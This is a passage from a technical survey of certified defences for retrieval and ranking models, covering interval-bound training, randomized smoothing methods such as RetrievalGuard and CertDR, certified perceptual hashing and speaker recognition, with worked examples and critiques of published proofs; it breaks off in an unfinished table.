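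Suppose the wrong item is at (0.42, 0.5) instead of (0.8, 0.5). Its smallest possible distance is 0.12, which is less than the relevant item's largest distance of 0.141, so the separate bounds can't prove that the relevant item is always closer. Comparing the distances directly can. The two items differ only in the first coordinate, so only that coordinate determines which is closer to the embedding. The embedding's first coordinate is at most 0.3, where it differs from the relevant item's by 0.10 and from the wrong item's by 0.12, so the relevant item is always closer.

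The margin lemma can be improved in the same way. The embedding has to move at least this far before w is as close as r:

(‖z − w‖² − ‖z − r‖²) / (2‖w − r‖)

This distance is never less than half the margin between the two candidates. The two distances are equal when z lies on the straight line between r and w, because the embedding can then move directly away from r and towards w. If the relevant item is at distance 0.50 and the wrong one at 0.62, half the margin is 0.06. But if the two items are 0.40 apart, the embedding has to move 0.168, nearly three times as far.

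For recall at K, the query has a certified hit if the comparison fails for at most K − 1 wrong candidates. The method doesn't help with candidate attacks because the attacker can move r and w independently, so the separate bounds already describe the worst case.

### Training for tighter bounds

With an encoder trained in the ordinary way, the conditions in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* failed for every query and candidate tested. The paper therefore trains encoders to have narrower bounds.

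The main method, Tightly Bounding Training (TBT), starts from the triplet loss. Each training example has an image a, an image p of the same class and an image n of another class. The triplet loss is:

T = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1)

It is zero once n is farther from a than p is by at least 1. TBT adds a penalty for loose bounds:

κ × T + (1 − κ) × [Reg(a, p) + Reg(a, n)]

When an attacker alters a, its distance to x can vary between a lower and an upper bound. Reg(a, x) is the larger of the gaps between the true distance d(a, x) and these two bounds. If the true distance is 0.6 and the bounds are 0.4 and 0.9, Reg is 0.3. Training starts with κ = 1 and an attack budget of zero. Between steps 2,000 and 10,000, κ falls to 0.5 and the budget rises to 0.2 for grey images or 2/255 for colour ones.

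An encoder can halve the penalty, Reg, by halving every embedding, but this changes no ranks and proves nothing new, because the distances shrink along with the bounds. The fixed gap of 1 in the triplet loss discourages this shrinking. Dividing the looseness by the typical distance between images would avoid the problem, although the paper doesn't test this change.

The second method, Fine-tuning to Candidates with Tighter Bounds (FCTB), adjusts a trained encoder to a known candidate set. For every pair of candidates c₁ and c₂, it adds up:

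κ × (distance between the old and new embeddings of c₁) + (1 − κ) × Reg(c₁, c₂)

The first part preserves the existing search results and the second tightens the bounds. In the experiments, κ is 0.2 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other datasets. FCTB needs no class labels, but the operator must have the candidates before training. On a shopping site that adds products every day, fine-tuning would not have included the newest items. The paper leaves the effect of such additions to future work.

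Both methods lowered recall when there was no attack. The table's figures for a random order are estimates based on about 100 relevant images among 1,000 candidates.

| Dataset | Training | Recall at 1 | Recall at 10 | Recall at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary triplet loss | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | TBT | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| MNIST | TBT, then FCTB | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary triplet loss | 89% | 98% | 99% |
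| Fashion-MNIST | TBT | 62% | 93% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TBT, then FCTB | 64% | 94% | 98% |
| CIFAR10 | ordinary triplet loss | 58% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR10 | TBT | 18% | 81% | 97% |
| CIFAR10 | TBT, then FCTB | 19% | 82% | 97% |
| Any of the three | none, random order | 10% | 65% | 99% |

TBT lowers recall at 1 by 5 points on MNIST, 27 on Fashion-MNIST and 40 on CIFAR10. FCTB changes these figures by at most 2 points. The paper suggests that tighter bounds make the embeddings less varied. It also argues that the drop in recall is not a practical problem when K is large, because the gap to the other methods closes.

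That argument is weak for these datasets because, at K = 40, a random ranking would find an image of the right class for about 99% of queries. TBT's 97% on CIFAR10 is no better than chance. At K = 1, its recall is 18%, compared with 10% for chance, so the encoder has lost most of its ability to find similar colour photos.

This trade-off may be partly due to the choice of settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, studied the same trade-off for classifiers. They searched for the settings at which neither clean nor certified accuracy could rise without the other falling, rather than comparing methods at one setting each. For most methods, the search found settings that beat the published results, but newer methods improved on older ones by less than earlier papers had suggested. TBT has results for only one final value of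 κ, so a similar search might find a better balance.

Newer training methods for classifiers, such as SABR and MTL-IBP, could also help. SABR propagates a smaller box around an attacked image instead of one covering the whole budget. MTL-IBP combines the loss on attacked images with the loss from interval bounds. Kaulen and colleagues found that SABR generally did best when the priority was clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP when it was certified accuracy. IBP is still the basis of the best methods for certified training, despite its loose ranges.

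Classifier studies also tend to use IBP only for training and then run a slower, more exact verifier on the trained network. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* uses IBP for both training and verification, so a stronger verifier might certify more queries without retraining.

### Where training collapsed

The same paper tests TBT on the CUB bird photos at 224 by 224 pixels, with a VGG encoder much deeper than the six-layer network in the other experiments. Training collapsed, and the encoder gave every test image the same embedding. The paper attributes the collapse to the very loose bounds that IBP produces for deep architectures, which made the penalty in the loss extremely large.

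The loss function shows why an encoder would end up in that state. If all images have the same embedding, every distance and every bound is zero, so Reg is zero. The triplet loss is then 1, and with κ = 0.5 the total is 0.5. An encoder that separates images has a lower total only if its two Reg terms add up to less than 1 − T, where T is its triplet loss. When the bounds are very loose, the Reg terms exceed that limit and the constant encoder has the lower loss.

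A collapsed encoder can't be certified, because all its candidates are tied in distance and the rank lemma counts a candidate as farther away only if the inequality is strict. But software that breaks ties by listing order would still report ordinary recall close to chance, which is high at K = 40 on a ten-class dataset and could be mistaken for success.

### Certified perceptual hashing

Perceptual hashing turns an image into a short code that should change little when someone resizes or compresses the image. Platforms use it to compare uploads with databases of known illegal images. Two images match if the distance between their codes is at most a fixed threshold, so the system doesn't rank anything. But certifying it still requires bounding the output of an image encoder.

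Yang and colleagues certify their system, CertPHash, against evasion attacks, which alter a known image so that its code no longer matches the original's, and collision attacks, which alter an image so that its code matches a different image's.

CertPHash is a neural network that learns to reproduce the codes of an existing system, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The anti-evasion term in its training loss is an upper bound on the distance between an altered image's code and the correct code. The anti-collision term penalises pairs of different images if a lower bound on the distance between their codes falls below the matching threshold. Two other terms keep the ranges inside the network narrow and stable while the budget grows.

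The table shows the share of photos from the COCO collection for which a verifier proved that no evasion is possible.

| Training | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| On attacked images (8/255) | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash (8/255) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are not certified recall, because computing that from the bounds would also require the distances to the other images in the database. For PhotoDNA codes, the matching threshold is a total change of 1,800 across 144 numbers, so an altered image can change each number by 12.5 on average and still match. By the margin lemma, the right image is certain to stay in first place when the code moves by up to 1,800 only if the nearest wrong image is more than 3,600 farther away than the right one.

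Collision proofs are much harder. The verifier must work backwards from a range of codes to a region that contains every image with such a code, then show that the regions for different images don't overlap. Yang and colleagues did this only for MNIST digits and a four-layer network, because the verifier couldn't handle larger models, and they searched only within 96/255 of each original image. At the matching threshold, they certified 95.41% of digits against collisions, compared with 0% for the two other networks.

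For photographs, they have only attack results for collisions. In one test, they altered 6,000 safe images to try to make them match images from a pornography dataset. With CertPHash trained at 8/255, the attack succeeded for 0.04% of the images at a budget of 16/255 and for 21.28% at 32/255.

All the photos were 64 by 64 pixels, and the main network had 3 million parameters. Yang and colleagues also trained versions with 20 million and 100 million parameters but report only training times for these. Their results show that certified training can work for a deeper image encoder than the six-layer one used with TBT. The fixed target codes probably help, because a network that gave every image the same code would have a large error. Ordinary retrieval encoders have no such targets, and a 224-by-224 photo has 12 times as many pixels, so the CUB failure remains unsolved.

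### Newer bounds on image and text encoders

Progress since then has come mostly from classifiers designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to billions of parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier work by 8% at a radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. Deterministic certificates are therefore no longer limited to tiny images. Poor results on ImageNet had long been the main criticism of Lipschitz methods.

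LipNeXt isn't yet a retrieval model, and its paper leaves training on large collections of image–text pairs, like those used to train CLIP, to future work. For image–text search, Xia and colleagues use smoothing instead to get their certificate. The certified radius also grows with the margin between the retrieved text and its competitors.

*LipSim* (2023) is closer to retrieval. It is an image-similarity measure built on a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it has certified results for judging which of two images is more like a third. This task resembles retrieval at K = 1 with only two candidates. LipSim also found similar images in a larger search with both original and attacked queries, but that result was empirical, not certified. Because the measure has a known Lipschitz constant, an evaluator could apply the margin lemma to the same rankings and report certified recall at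 any K.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much a convolutional text classifier's output can change per edit, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The method computes a certified radius in a single run of the network, about 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, it certifies 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. A similar bound for a text encoder would certify recall through the margin lemma, but these results suggest that the guarantee would cover only a few typing errors.

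## Certifying recall by averaging over random noise

Interval bounds become too loose in a deep encoder because they track the perturbation through every layer. Randomized smoothing, first developed for classifiers, uses only the encoder's output. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of an image, embeds the copies and averages the embeddings. The output of this smoothed model changes slowly with the input, whichever encoder is used.

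The method works on full-size photographs, but every certificate takes thousands of runs of the encoder.

### Why the average changes slowly

The noise is usually Gaussian: each colour value in the image gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. (Text needs a different kind of noise, because words aren't numbers.) If h is the encoder, the smoothed model is:

g(x) = the average of h(x + z) over all noise z

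Suppose an attacker changes the image by an l2 distance of 0.1σ. The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud around it, and the noisy copies of the altered image form a cloud of the same shape 0.1σ away. The clouds overlap by 96%, so only the remaining 4% can make their average embeddings differ. If every embedding has length at most F, swapping one for another changes it by at most 2F. The average therefore moves by at most 4% of 2F, or 0.08F, even if the encoder gives very different embeddings to similar images.

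Wu and colleagues prove the general version for RetrievalGuard:

‖g(x) − g(x + δ)‖ ≤ 2F × [2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1]

Φ(t) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of t, so Φ(0) is 1/2. The expression in square brackets is the share of each cloud that doesn't overlap the other. It depends only on the size of the change relative to σ, not on the number of pixels.

Wu and colleagues also describe an encoder for which the two sides of the formula are equal. It outputs one fixed vector for inputs on one side of a boundary and the opposite vector for those on the other. The formula therefore cannot be tightened without assuming more about the encoder.

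### RetrievalGuard's radius

By the margin lemma, a hit at K = 1 survives as long as the embedding moves by less than half the margin d. Setting the bound above equal to d/2 and solving for the size of the change gives the certified radius:

r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d / 8F)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Two embeddings of length at most F are at most 2F apart, so d can't exceed 2F, and the radius can't exceed 2σ Φ⁻¹(3/4), or about 1.35σ.

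That ceiling is low for a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by one step on the 0-to-255 scale produces an l2 change of 1.52. RetrievalGuard therefore can't certify any query against an l-infinity budget of 1/255 at σ = 1, the largest noise level that Wu and colleagues test. Noise at that level already has a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white.

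Wu and colleagues also derive a simpler radius from a single Lipschitz constant but reject it as too loose. The radius they use instead is only slightly larger. At the largest possible margin it is 1.35σ instead of 1.25σ, and at small margins the two are almost identical.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible noise. RetrievalGuard averages n noisy copies of each image and subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the margin:

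allowance = 4 × √(8F² ln(4(k + 1)/α) / 3n)

Here k is the number of dimensions in the embedding and α is the permitted chance of error. With F = 1, k = 128, α = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the allowance is 0.068. The table uses this allowance with two margins from the earlier margin-lemma example. It treats the distances in that example as distances between averaged embeddings and sets σ to 1.

| K | Margin | Radius with exact averages | Margin after the allowance | Radius after the allowance |
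|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.075 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Sampling error removes more than half of the radius at K = 1 but only a fifth at K = 3. The K = 3 row relies on the extension of the margin lemma to larger K.

The proof behind the allowance has a gap. The margin depends on the query and every stored item, because any item might be nearest, but the appendix proof adds up only four errors. Four are enough for the wrong items, because the proof uses the wrong item that is nearest under the exact averages, and that choice doesn't depend on the noise.

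Among the relevant items, the method uses the one nearest in the sampled averages. This choice depends on the noise and favours items that look close by luck, so a bound for one item picked in advance doesn't cover it.

Making the allowance cover every relevant item repairs the proof and changes the results only slightly. The allowance rises from 0.068 to 0.070 with five relevant items per query. With a hundred, it rises to 0.078, and the smaller radius in the table falls from 0.033 to 0.027. An evaluator could also avoid the problem by choosing the relevant item with the plain encoder before drawing any noise. The published results are therefore probably close to correct.

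The certificate applies to the exact average, but a live search has to use a sampled one. At the edge of the certified radius, the exact average may favour the right item only slightly, so a small sampling error could reverse the order. A service that needs the guarantee to hold for its actual results must also allow for this second sampling error.

### RetrievalGuard's experiments

The main experiments use a ResNet50 encoder and Online-Products, a collection of about 120,000 product photos. Wu and colleagues test σ at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At low σ the model certifies many queries, but only at small radii. Raising σ allows larger radii but makes the model retrieve the right class less often.

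Training the encoder on noisy images improves certified recall at every noise level. An encoder trained only on clean photos must embed noisy copies that are unlike anything in its training data. At σ = 1, a typical noisy copy is about 388 from the original photo in l2 distance, hundreds of times the largest radius the method could certify.

The number of samples mainly affects abstentions, the queries that the sampled model gets right but can't certify. About 14% of queries are abstentions at n = 10,000, where the allowance is 0.215, compared with 4% at n = 100,000. Going from 100,000 to a million samples improves certified recall only slightly. Longer embeddings also help, even though they increase the allowance a little. Wu and colleagues argue that the extra dimensions let the encoder separate different products by larger margins.

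In RetrievalGuard's experiments, averaging over 100,000 noisy copies of one image takes about three minutes on a Tesla P40 graphics card. The method smooths the stored images too, so preparing a gallery of 1,000 would take 50 hours on one card. The operator can store those results, but every new query still takes three minutes, which is far too slow for a shopping site.

Smoothing the gallery makes all the stored embeddings change slowly too, so the same radius holds if the attacker alters every stored image and leaves the query alone. Wu and colleagues don't use this benefit. With a suitable sampling allowance, an evaluator could report certified recall under candidate attacks without running the encoder again.

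### Smoothed distances

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* averages distances instead of embeddings. With embeddings of length one, the smoothed distance between a query q and a candidate c is:

sd(q, c) = the average over z of ½ ‖h(q + z) − h(c)‖

The factor of ½ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Whenever a quantity between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most ε/σ if the input moves by ε. This gives a lower and an upper bound on each distance under attack:

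lo(c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(sd) − ε/σ)

hi(c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(sd) + ε/σ)

The paper puts these bounds into the same rank lemma as its interval bounds, so the certificate works for any K.

Suppose σ is 1 and the smoothed distance is 0.30 for the relevant candidate and 0.45 for a wrong one. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives −0.524 and −0.126, which are 0.399 apart. The attack can raise the relevant candidate's value by at most ε and lower the wrong one's by at most ε, so the relevant candidate keeps the smaller smoothed distance for every ε below about 0.199.

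Sampling error lowers this limit too. With N noisy copies and |C| candidates, each estimated distance could be off by:

t = √(ln(2|C|/β) / 2N)

For 1,000 candidates, 100,000 copies and an error rate β of 0.01, t is 0.0078, which lowers the limit on ε in the example from 0.199 to 0.178. Unlike RetrievalGuard's allowance, this allowance covers all the candidates at once. On the scale of ordinary distances, it reduces a margin by 0.031, compared with 0.068 for RetrievalGuard's.

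The limit on how far a candidate may move from its original rank is harder to certify here, because sampling gives only a range for that rank and the test must allow for that uncertainty. The simpler check, that the worst rank under attack is at most K, avoids this problem and needs only the bounds lo and hi.

Certification takes far more computation for a candidate attack than for a query attack. For a query attack, the method embeds 100,000 noisy queries and 1,000 clean candidates, which takes 101,000 runs. For a candidate attack, it embeds 100,000 noisy copies of each of the 1,000 candidates and one clean query, which takes 100,000,001 runs.

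The noisy candidates don't depend on the query, so an operator could embed them once. But each smoothed distance averages over individual embeddings, so the operator would have to store all 100 million, which take about 51 gigabytes at 128 dimensions and four bytes per number. RetrievalGuard stores only one average embedding per image.

### What smoothed distances certified

The experiments use 224-by-224 photos of birds (CUB), cars (CARS) and products (SOP), with 100 queries and 1,000 candidates for each collection. They show how much training on noisy images matters. The table, from *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses*, gives results for σ = 1, 100,000 noisy copies and query attacks with an l2 budget of 0.01. Because the exact ranks are unknown, even the recall without an attack is a lower bound.

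| Photos | Noise in training | Recall at 50, no attack | Certified recall at 50 | Recall at 300, no attack | Certified recall at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | no | 9% | 5% | 52% | 27% |
| CUB | yes | 42% | 25% | 85% | 65% |
| CARS | no | 7% | 0% | 52% | 23% |
| CARS | yes | 30% | 20% | 74% | 44% |
| SOP | no | 6% | 2% | 21% | 10% |
| SOP | yes | 33% | 24% | 62% | 42% |

With ordinary distances and no noise, recall at 50 is at least 96% on all three collections, and recall at 1 is 45% for birds, 56% for cars and 75% for products. Certified recall at 1 with smoothed distances is at most 3%.

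The next table shows the effect of changing σ or the number of copies N. Every row uses K = 300, query attacks and encoders trained on noisy images.

| Photos | σ | N | Recall, no attack | Certified, budget 0.01 | Certified, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| CUB | 1 | 100,000 | 85% | 65% | 42% |
| CUB | 1 | 1,000,000 | 92% | 82% | 54% |
| CARS | 0.1 | 100,000 | 99% | 76% | 0% |
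| CARS | 1 | 100,000 | 74% | 44% | 32% |
| CARS | 1 | 1,000,000 | 88% | 72% | 40% |
| SOP | 0.1 | 100,000 | 86% | 39% | 0% |
| SOP | 1 | 100,000 | 62% | 42% | 21% |
| SOP | 1 | 1,000,000 | 76% | 61% | 27% |

Low noise preserves recall but certifies nothing at the larger budget. When σ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, each value of Φ⁻¹ can shift by 0.5. A relevant candidate with a smoothed distance of 0.30 is then guaranteed to stay ahead of a wrong one only if the wrong one's smoothed distance is above 0.68, more than twice as far. At σ = 1, a distance of 0.34 would be enough.

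Using ten times as many copies raises certified recall at the smaller budget by 17 to 28 points, which means that many of the failures at 100,000 copies come from sampling error rather than the encoder. Each figure in the table comes from only 100 queries, so small differences, such as the 5-point gap between the two noise levels on CUB, could easily be due to chance.

One row for cars in the paper's table of noise levels appears to contain a copying error. At σ = 0.1, recall at 300 without an attack is 99% in the row for a budget of 0.01 but 52% in the row for 0.05. Recall without an attack can't depend on the attack budget, and the lower figures match those of a different model.

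These results are weaker than they look because the budgets are tiny. An l2 budget of 0.01 lets an attacker change six of the 150,528 colour values by one step each on the 0-to-255 scale. A budget of 0.05 allows 162 such changes.

The values of K are also large enough to make recall easy. With about ten relevant images per query on CUB and CARS, 300 randomly chosen candidates would include at least one for about 97% of queries, and 50 would include one for about 40%. A system that ignored the query and always returned the same random images would reach those figures under any query attack. None of the certified scores on CUB or CARS at K = 50 or 300 is clearly higher than this baseline.

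Chance-level recall is harder to calculate for SOP. The dataset has only about five photos per product, so a purely random draw of 1,000 candidates from the 60,501 test images would leave most queries without a correct match. Since recall at 50 is 100% with ordinary distances, the draw must have included a correct match for each query, although the paper describes it as random.

### Smoothing an encoder without retraining it

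Retraining a large encoder such as CLIP on noisy images takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues instead leave the encoder unchanged and add two small networks, a denoiser before it and a module after it that corrects the embedding. They train only these two networks, to make the embeddings of noisy images resemble those of clean ones.

Their certificate starts from a score S, which is ½ × (1 + the average cosine between the embeddings of the noisy copies and the clean image). For any attack of size at most ε, provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ, they prove:

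cosine between the attacked smoothed embedding and the clean embedding ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

If the average cosine is 0.8, S is 0.9. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the cosine under attack is at least 0.72.

This bound alone guarantees little about ranking. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees, and the attack might move the embedding that far away from the right item and towards a wrong one. The right item is certain to stay ahead only if the wrong one was at least 88 degrees farther from the clean embedding. A useful retrieval certificate must also account for where the competing items are, as Xia and colleagues do in a separate result for image–text search.

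### Composed image retrieval

In composed image retrieval, the query is a picture plus a text instruction, such as a photo of a kettle and the words "the same, but in blue". *Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance*, published in the CVPR 2026 Findings, certifies these searches when the attacker can change the picture but not the text.

The system adds the smoothed embedding v of the picture to the embedding u of the text and ranks candidates by their cosine with the sum. For a target image t and a competitor c, the margin has an image term and a text term:

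(‖v − c‖² − ‖v − t‖²) + (‖u − c‖² − ‖u − t‖²)

The attack can't change the text term. If the instruction fits the target better than it fits the competitor, the text term gives the target a fixed lead, and the attack has to move the picture's embedding farther to overcome it.

Let m be the ordinary margin ‖v − c‖ − ‖v − t‖, T the text term and v′ the picture's embedding after the attack. The theorem says that the target stays ahead if the embedding moves by less than:

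m/2 + T / (2(‖v′ − c‖ + ‖v′ − t‖))

The proof is correct and needs only the triangle inequality. The first part is the familiar half margin, and the second is the text's contribution.

An evaluator doesn't know v′ in advance, so the paper replaces the sum of the two distances with 4, its largest possible value. When T is positive, the text's original contribution is at least T/8, so replacing it with T/8 is safe. The supplement mistakenly calls 4 a lower bound on the sum and concludes that the original term is at most T/8. If that were true, the certified guarantee could be too strong, but the final formula is valid despite the error in the explanation.

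Suppose the image margin is 0.12 and the text's cosine with the target is 0.12 higher than with the competitor. T is then 0.24, and the text adds 0.03 to the half margin of 0.06. With RetrievalGuard's formula and σ = 1, the radius rises from 0.075 to 0.11, before accounting for sampling error.

Sampling error is also easier to handle here because only the query picture is noisy. An error in its embedding changes every distance by at most the size of that error, so one bound covers all the candidates and avoids the gap in RetrievalGuard's proof. With 128 dimensions, 100,000 copies and α = 0.01, allowing for sampling error is equivalent to reducing the margin by 0.029, less than half of RetrievalGuard's 0.068.

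The supplement also has a plot in which the paper's smoothing bound is much tighter than RetrievalGuard's at the same settings. RetrievalGuard's main bound is exact for some encoders, so a valid bound can't be tighter unless it uses more information about the encoder. The comparison may instead be with the simpler bound based on a single Lipschitz constant, which Wu and colleagues had already improved on.

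To enlarge the radius, the method also adds a shift to each picture along with the random noise. It computes this shift from gradients that depend on the picture and the text. The smoothing bound assumes that the same rule for adding noise applies to the original and the attacked picture. If the system recomputes the shift for every picture it receives, an attack changes both the picture and the shift, and the total change can exceed the budget. The proofs in the supplement don't cover this case. The certificate would need either a fixed shift or a limit on how much an attack can change the shift.

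The paper reports how often the method abstains.

| Noisy copies | Abstention rate | Prediction if the rate falls with √n |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.38 | (starting point) |
| 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 75,000 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The last column isn't in the paper. It assumes that the abstention rate is proportional to 1/√n, as the sampling error is, and it matches the paper's rates almost exactly. If the pattern continues, an abstention rate of 5% would require about 580,000 copies. RetrievalGuard's fall from 14% to 4% with ten times as many copies closely follows the same pattern.

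For GME-Qwen2-VL, an encoder with about two billion parameters, the paper uses only 1,000 copies, which takes about a minute per query. It reports good results under attack with this many copies, but a certificate would be very weak. Even with 128 dimensions and α = 0.01, a query would need a margin of about 0.29, without help from the text, for the method to prove any radius.

### Speaker recognition

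Identifying a speaker from a recording is much like retrieval at K = 1. The system stores one embedding per enrolled person, usually an average over several recordings, and returns the person nearest to the new recording. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, smooth only the new recording and then compare the two nearest people directly. If g is its smoothed embedding, and c₁ and c₂ are the nearest and second-nearest stored embeddings, all scaled to length one except g, the radius is:

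R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where p = 1/2 + g · (c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

The fraction measures how far g is from the boundary at which c₁ and c₂ are equally close. This combines smoothing with the direct comparison that improved the margin lemma, and it is not capped at 1.35σ.

But the theorem is wrong as stated, because the second-nearest person isn't always the one who can most easily become the nearest. Suppose the stored embeddings lie on a circle at 10, 12 and −13 degrees, and g points to 0 degrees with length 0.5. The formula uses the nearest two, at 10 and 12 degrees, and gives a radius of 0.12σ. The boundary between those two is at 11 degrees, but the boundary between the first and the third is at −1.5 degrees, much closer to g. Applied to the third person instead, the formula gives only 0.016σ, and for some encoders an attack of 0.02σ is enough to change the answer.

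An evaluator can correct this by computing the radius against every other person and keeping the smallest, which takes no extra runs of the encoder. The correction probably changes few results in real systems, where embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and different speakers are well separated.

Taking the smallest radius over all rivals would also prevent some abstentions, because it wouldn't matter who is second nearest. The published algorithm has to establish which two people are nearest, so it keeps drawing noise until the second is clearly nearer than the third, and abstains if it reaches the sample limit first.

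The stated error rate is a bigger problem. The algorithm uses an α of 0.001 for each distance, but all the distances must be right. Korzh and colleagues give the total chance of error as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), where K here is the number of enrolled people. At their default of 1,118 people, that is 67%. Even this figure assumes that the errors are independent, although all the distances use the same noise, and it does not account for the repeated attempts with more samples.

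This is an upper limit, and the real error rate is probably far lower. Still, a certificate should have a useful limit, and this one would be easy to fix. Reducing α to about 0.000009 would lower the total to 1% for a single attempt and increase the sampling allowance on p by about 27%. Korzh and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depends on α.

The tests used two encoders and three-second recordings from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, with σ = 0.01. Without smoothing, the encoders identify 95.0% and 88.3% of recordings correctly. Certified accuracy improves with longer recordings and more noise samples, and falls as more people enrol. Certifying a recording takes about 30 seconds with one encoder and 120 with the other.

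The new radius is only slightly better than that of an earlier method, Smoothed Embeddings. This is expected, since the earlier method also multiplies the distance to the boundary by a constant, and the two formulas almost agree at small radii. Both models are also much more robust to the attacks that Korzh and colleagues tried than the certificates suggest. Their plots of certified accuracy cover radii up to about 0.015, while their plot for PGD goes up to 1. They point out that stronger attacks could narrow the gap between empirical and certified robustness.

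### A larger radius for image search

The corrected speaker certificate also works for image retrieval at any K, although none of these papers uses it that way. The evaluator picks one relevant candidate with the plain encoder, smooths only the query, and computes the radius R against each wrong candidate. The K-th smallest of these radii is the certified radius for recall at K, because within it at most K − 1 wrong candidates can rank above the relevant one.

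If a relevant item is at distance 0.50, a wrong one is at 0.62, and the two are 0.40 apart, the direct comparison with σ = 1 gives a radius of 0.21. Allowing for sampling error across 1,000 candidates, with 100,000 noisy copies and a 1% chance of error, reduces the radius to 0.19. RetrievalGuard's formula gives 0.033 for the same distances. The difference comes partly from the form of the comparison and partly from sampling, since the direct method estimates one number for each wrong candidate instead of a whole embedding.

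The gain is even larger when the query includes text. In the composed-retrieval example, the published margin gives a radius of 0.11, while the direct comparison gives 0.60 if the target and the competitor are 0.40 apart. Neither figure accounts for sampling error. Real gains will depend on how far apart the competing items are, and nobody has yet measured the gains on a retrieval benchmark.

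## Certifying text rankers against changed words

Gaussian smoothing adds small random numbers to pixel values, but text has no such values. For example, there is no word 2% of the way from "kettle" to "teapot". A defender could add the noise to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but swapping one word for another changes the vector by a large amount, and most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word.

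Interval bounds also need word vectors as input. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) point out in *SAFER* that this rules out models that split words into pieces, as most current ones do. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a widely used language model, and got no usable result because the intervals grow exponentially with the model's depth.

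Ye and colleagues instead add noise by replacing words in a text at random with similar ones. They run the model on many such copies and combine the outputs. This gives a BERT classifier of film reviews a certified accuracy of 87.35%, even if the attacker may swap every word for a listed synonym. An undefended BERT classifies 91% of the reviews correctly without an attack and 20.1% under one.

In 2022, Chen Wu and colleagues (not the team behind RetrievalGuard) applied this idea to search in a method called CertDR. CertDR is for the second stage of search, where a model re-ranks a short list of documents.

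### Keeping outsiders out

CertDR proves a property called certified top-K robustness. A ranking model has it for a query if no document ranked below K can enter the first K places, however the attacker rewrites that document within the budget:

Rank(q, d′) > K for every document d ranked below K and every allowed rewriting d′ of d

The query and the first K documents stay as they are. The certified robust query percentage (CRQ) is the share of test queries for which the method proves this property.

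### CertDR step by step

1. Each word w has a synonym set. The attacker may replace w with any word in it, and may do this to every word of the document at once.
2. Each word also has a noise set, which contains its J nearest neighbours among the synonyms.
3. To smooth a document's score, CertDR replaces every word with a random member of its noise set, scores the result with the ordinary ranker and averages over many such copies. All scores lie between 0 and 1.
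4. For each document, CertDR computes o, a limit on how far any allowed rewriting can raise the smoothed score.
5. It certifies the query if the K-th document's score exceeds the next document's score by more than the largest o among the outsiders.

The limit in step 4 comes from overlap, as it does with Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise sets of "fast" and "quick" each have 100 words and share 98 of them. If the attacker swaps one for the other, 98% of the random copies are as likely as before, so the average score can rise by at most 0.02. For several swaps, the overlaps multiply. With overlaps of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the product is 0.84, so o is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. CertDR uses the synonym with the least overlap for each word, so o covers every rewriting without the need to list them.

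The certificate weakens as texts get longer. If every word had an overlap of 0.99, o would be 0.44 for a passage of 58 words, the average length in the MS MARCO passage collection. For a web document of 1,129 words, the average in the document collection, o would be almost exactly 1 and the certificate would be useless. Long documents can therefore be certified only if nearly all their words have an overlap of 1. A word has an overlap of 1 when it and its synonyms share one noise set, so swapping them doesn't change the smoothed ranker's output.

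Larger noise sets overlap more but distort the text more. When Ye and colleagues raised the maximum set size from 20 words to 100, certified accuracy on film reviews rose from 65.58% to 81.16% and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. At 1,000 words, ordinary accuracy fell from 88% to 67.54%, and certified accuracy also fell.

CertDR's theorem requires a word and its synonyms to have noise sets of equal size, a condition worth checking in any implementation. Ye and colleagues guarantee this by drawing a word's noise set from all words linked to it through a chain of synonyms. As described, CertDR draws the set from the word's own synonyms, so the sizes can differ, in which case the formula would overstate some overlaps.

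### Why a larger K can be easier

In this invented example, the query is "how to descale a kettle". The scores are exact smoothed scores, and only the descaling guide is relevant.

| Rank | Document | Score | o | Highest score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
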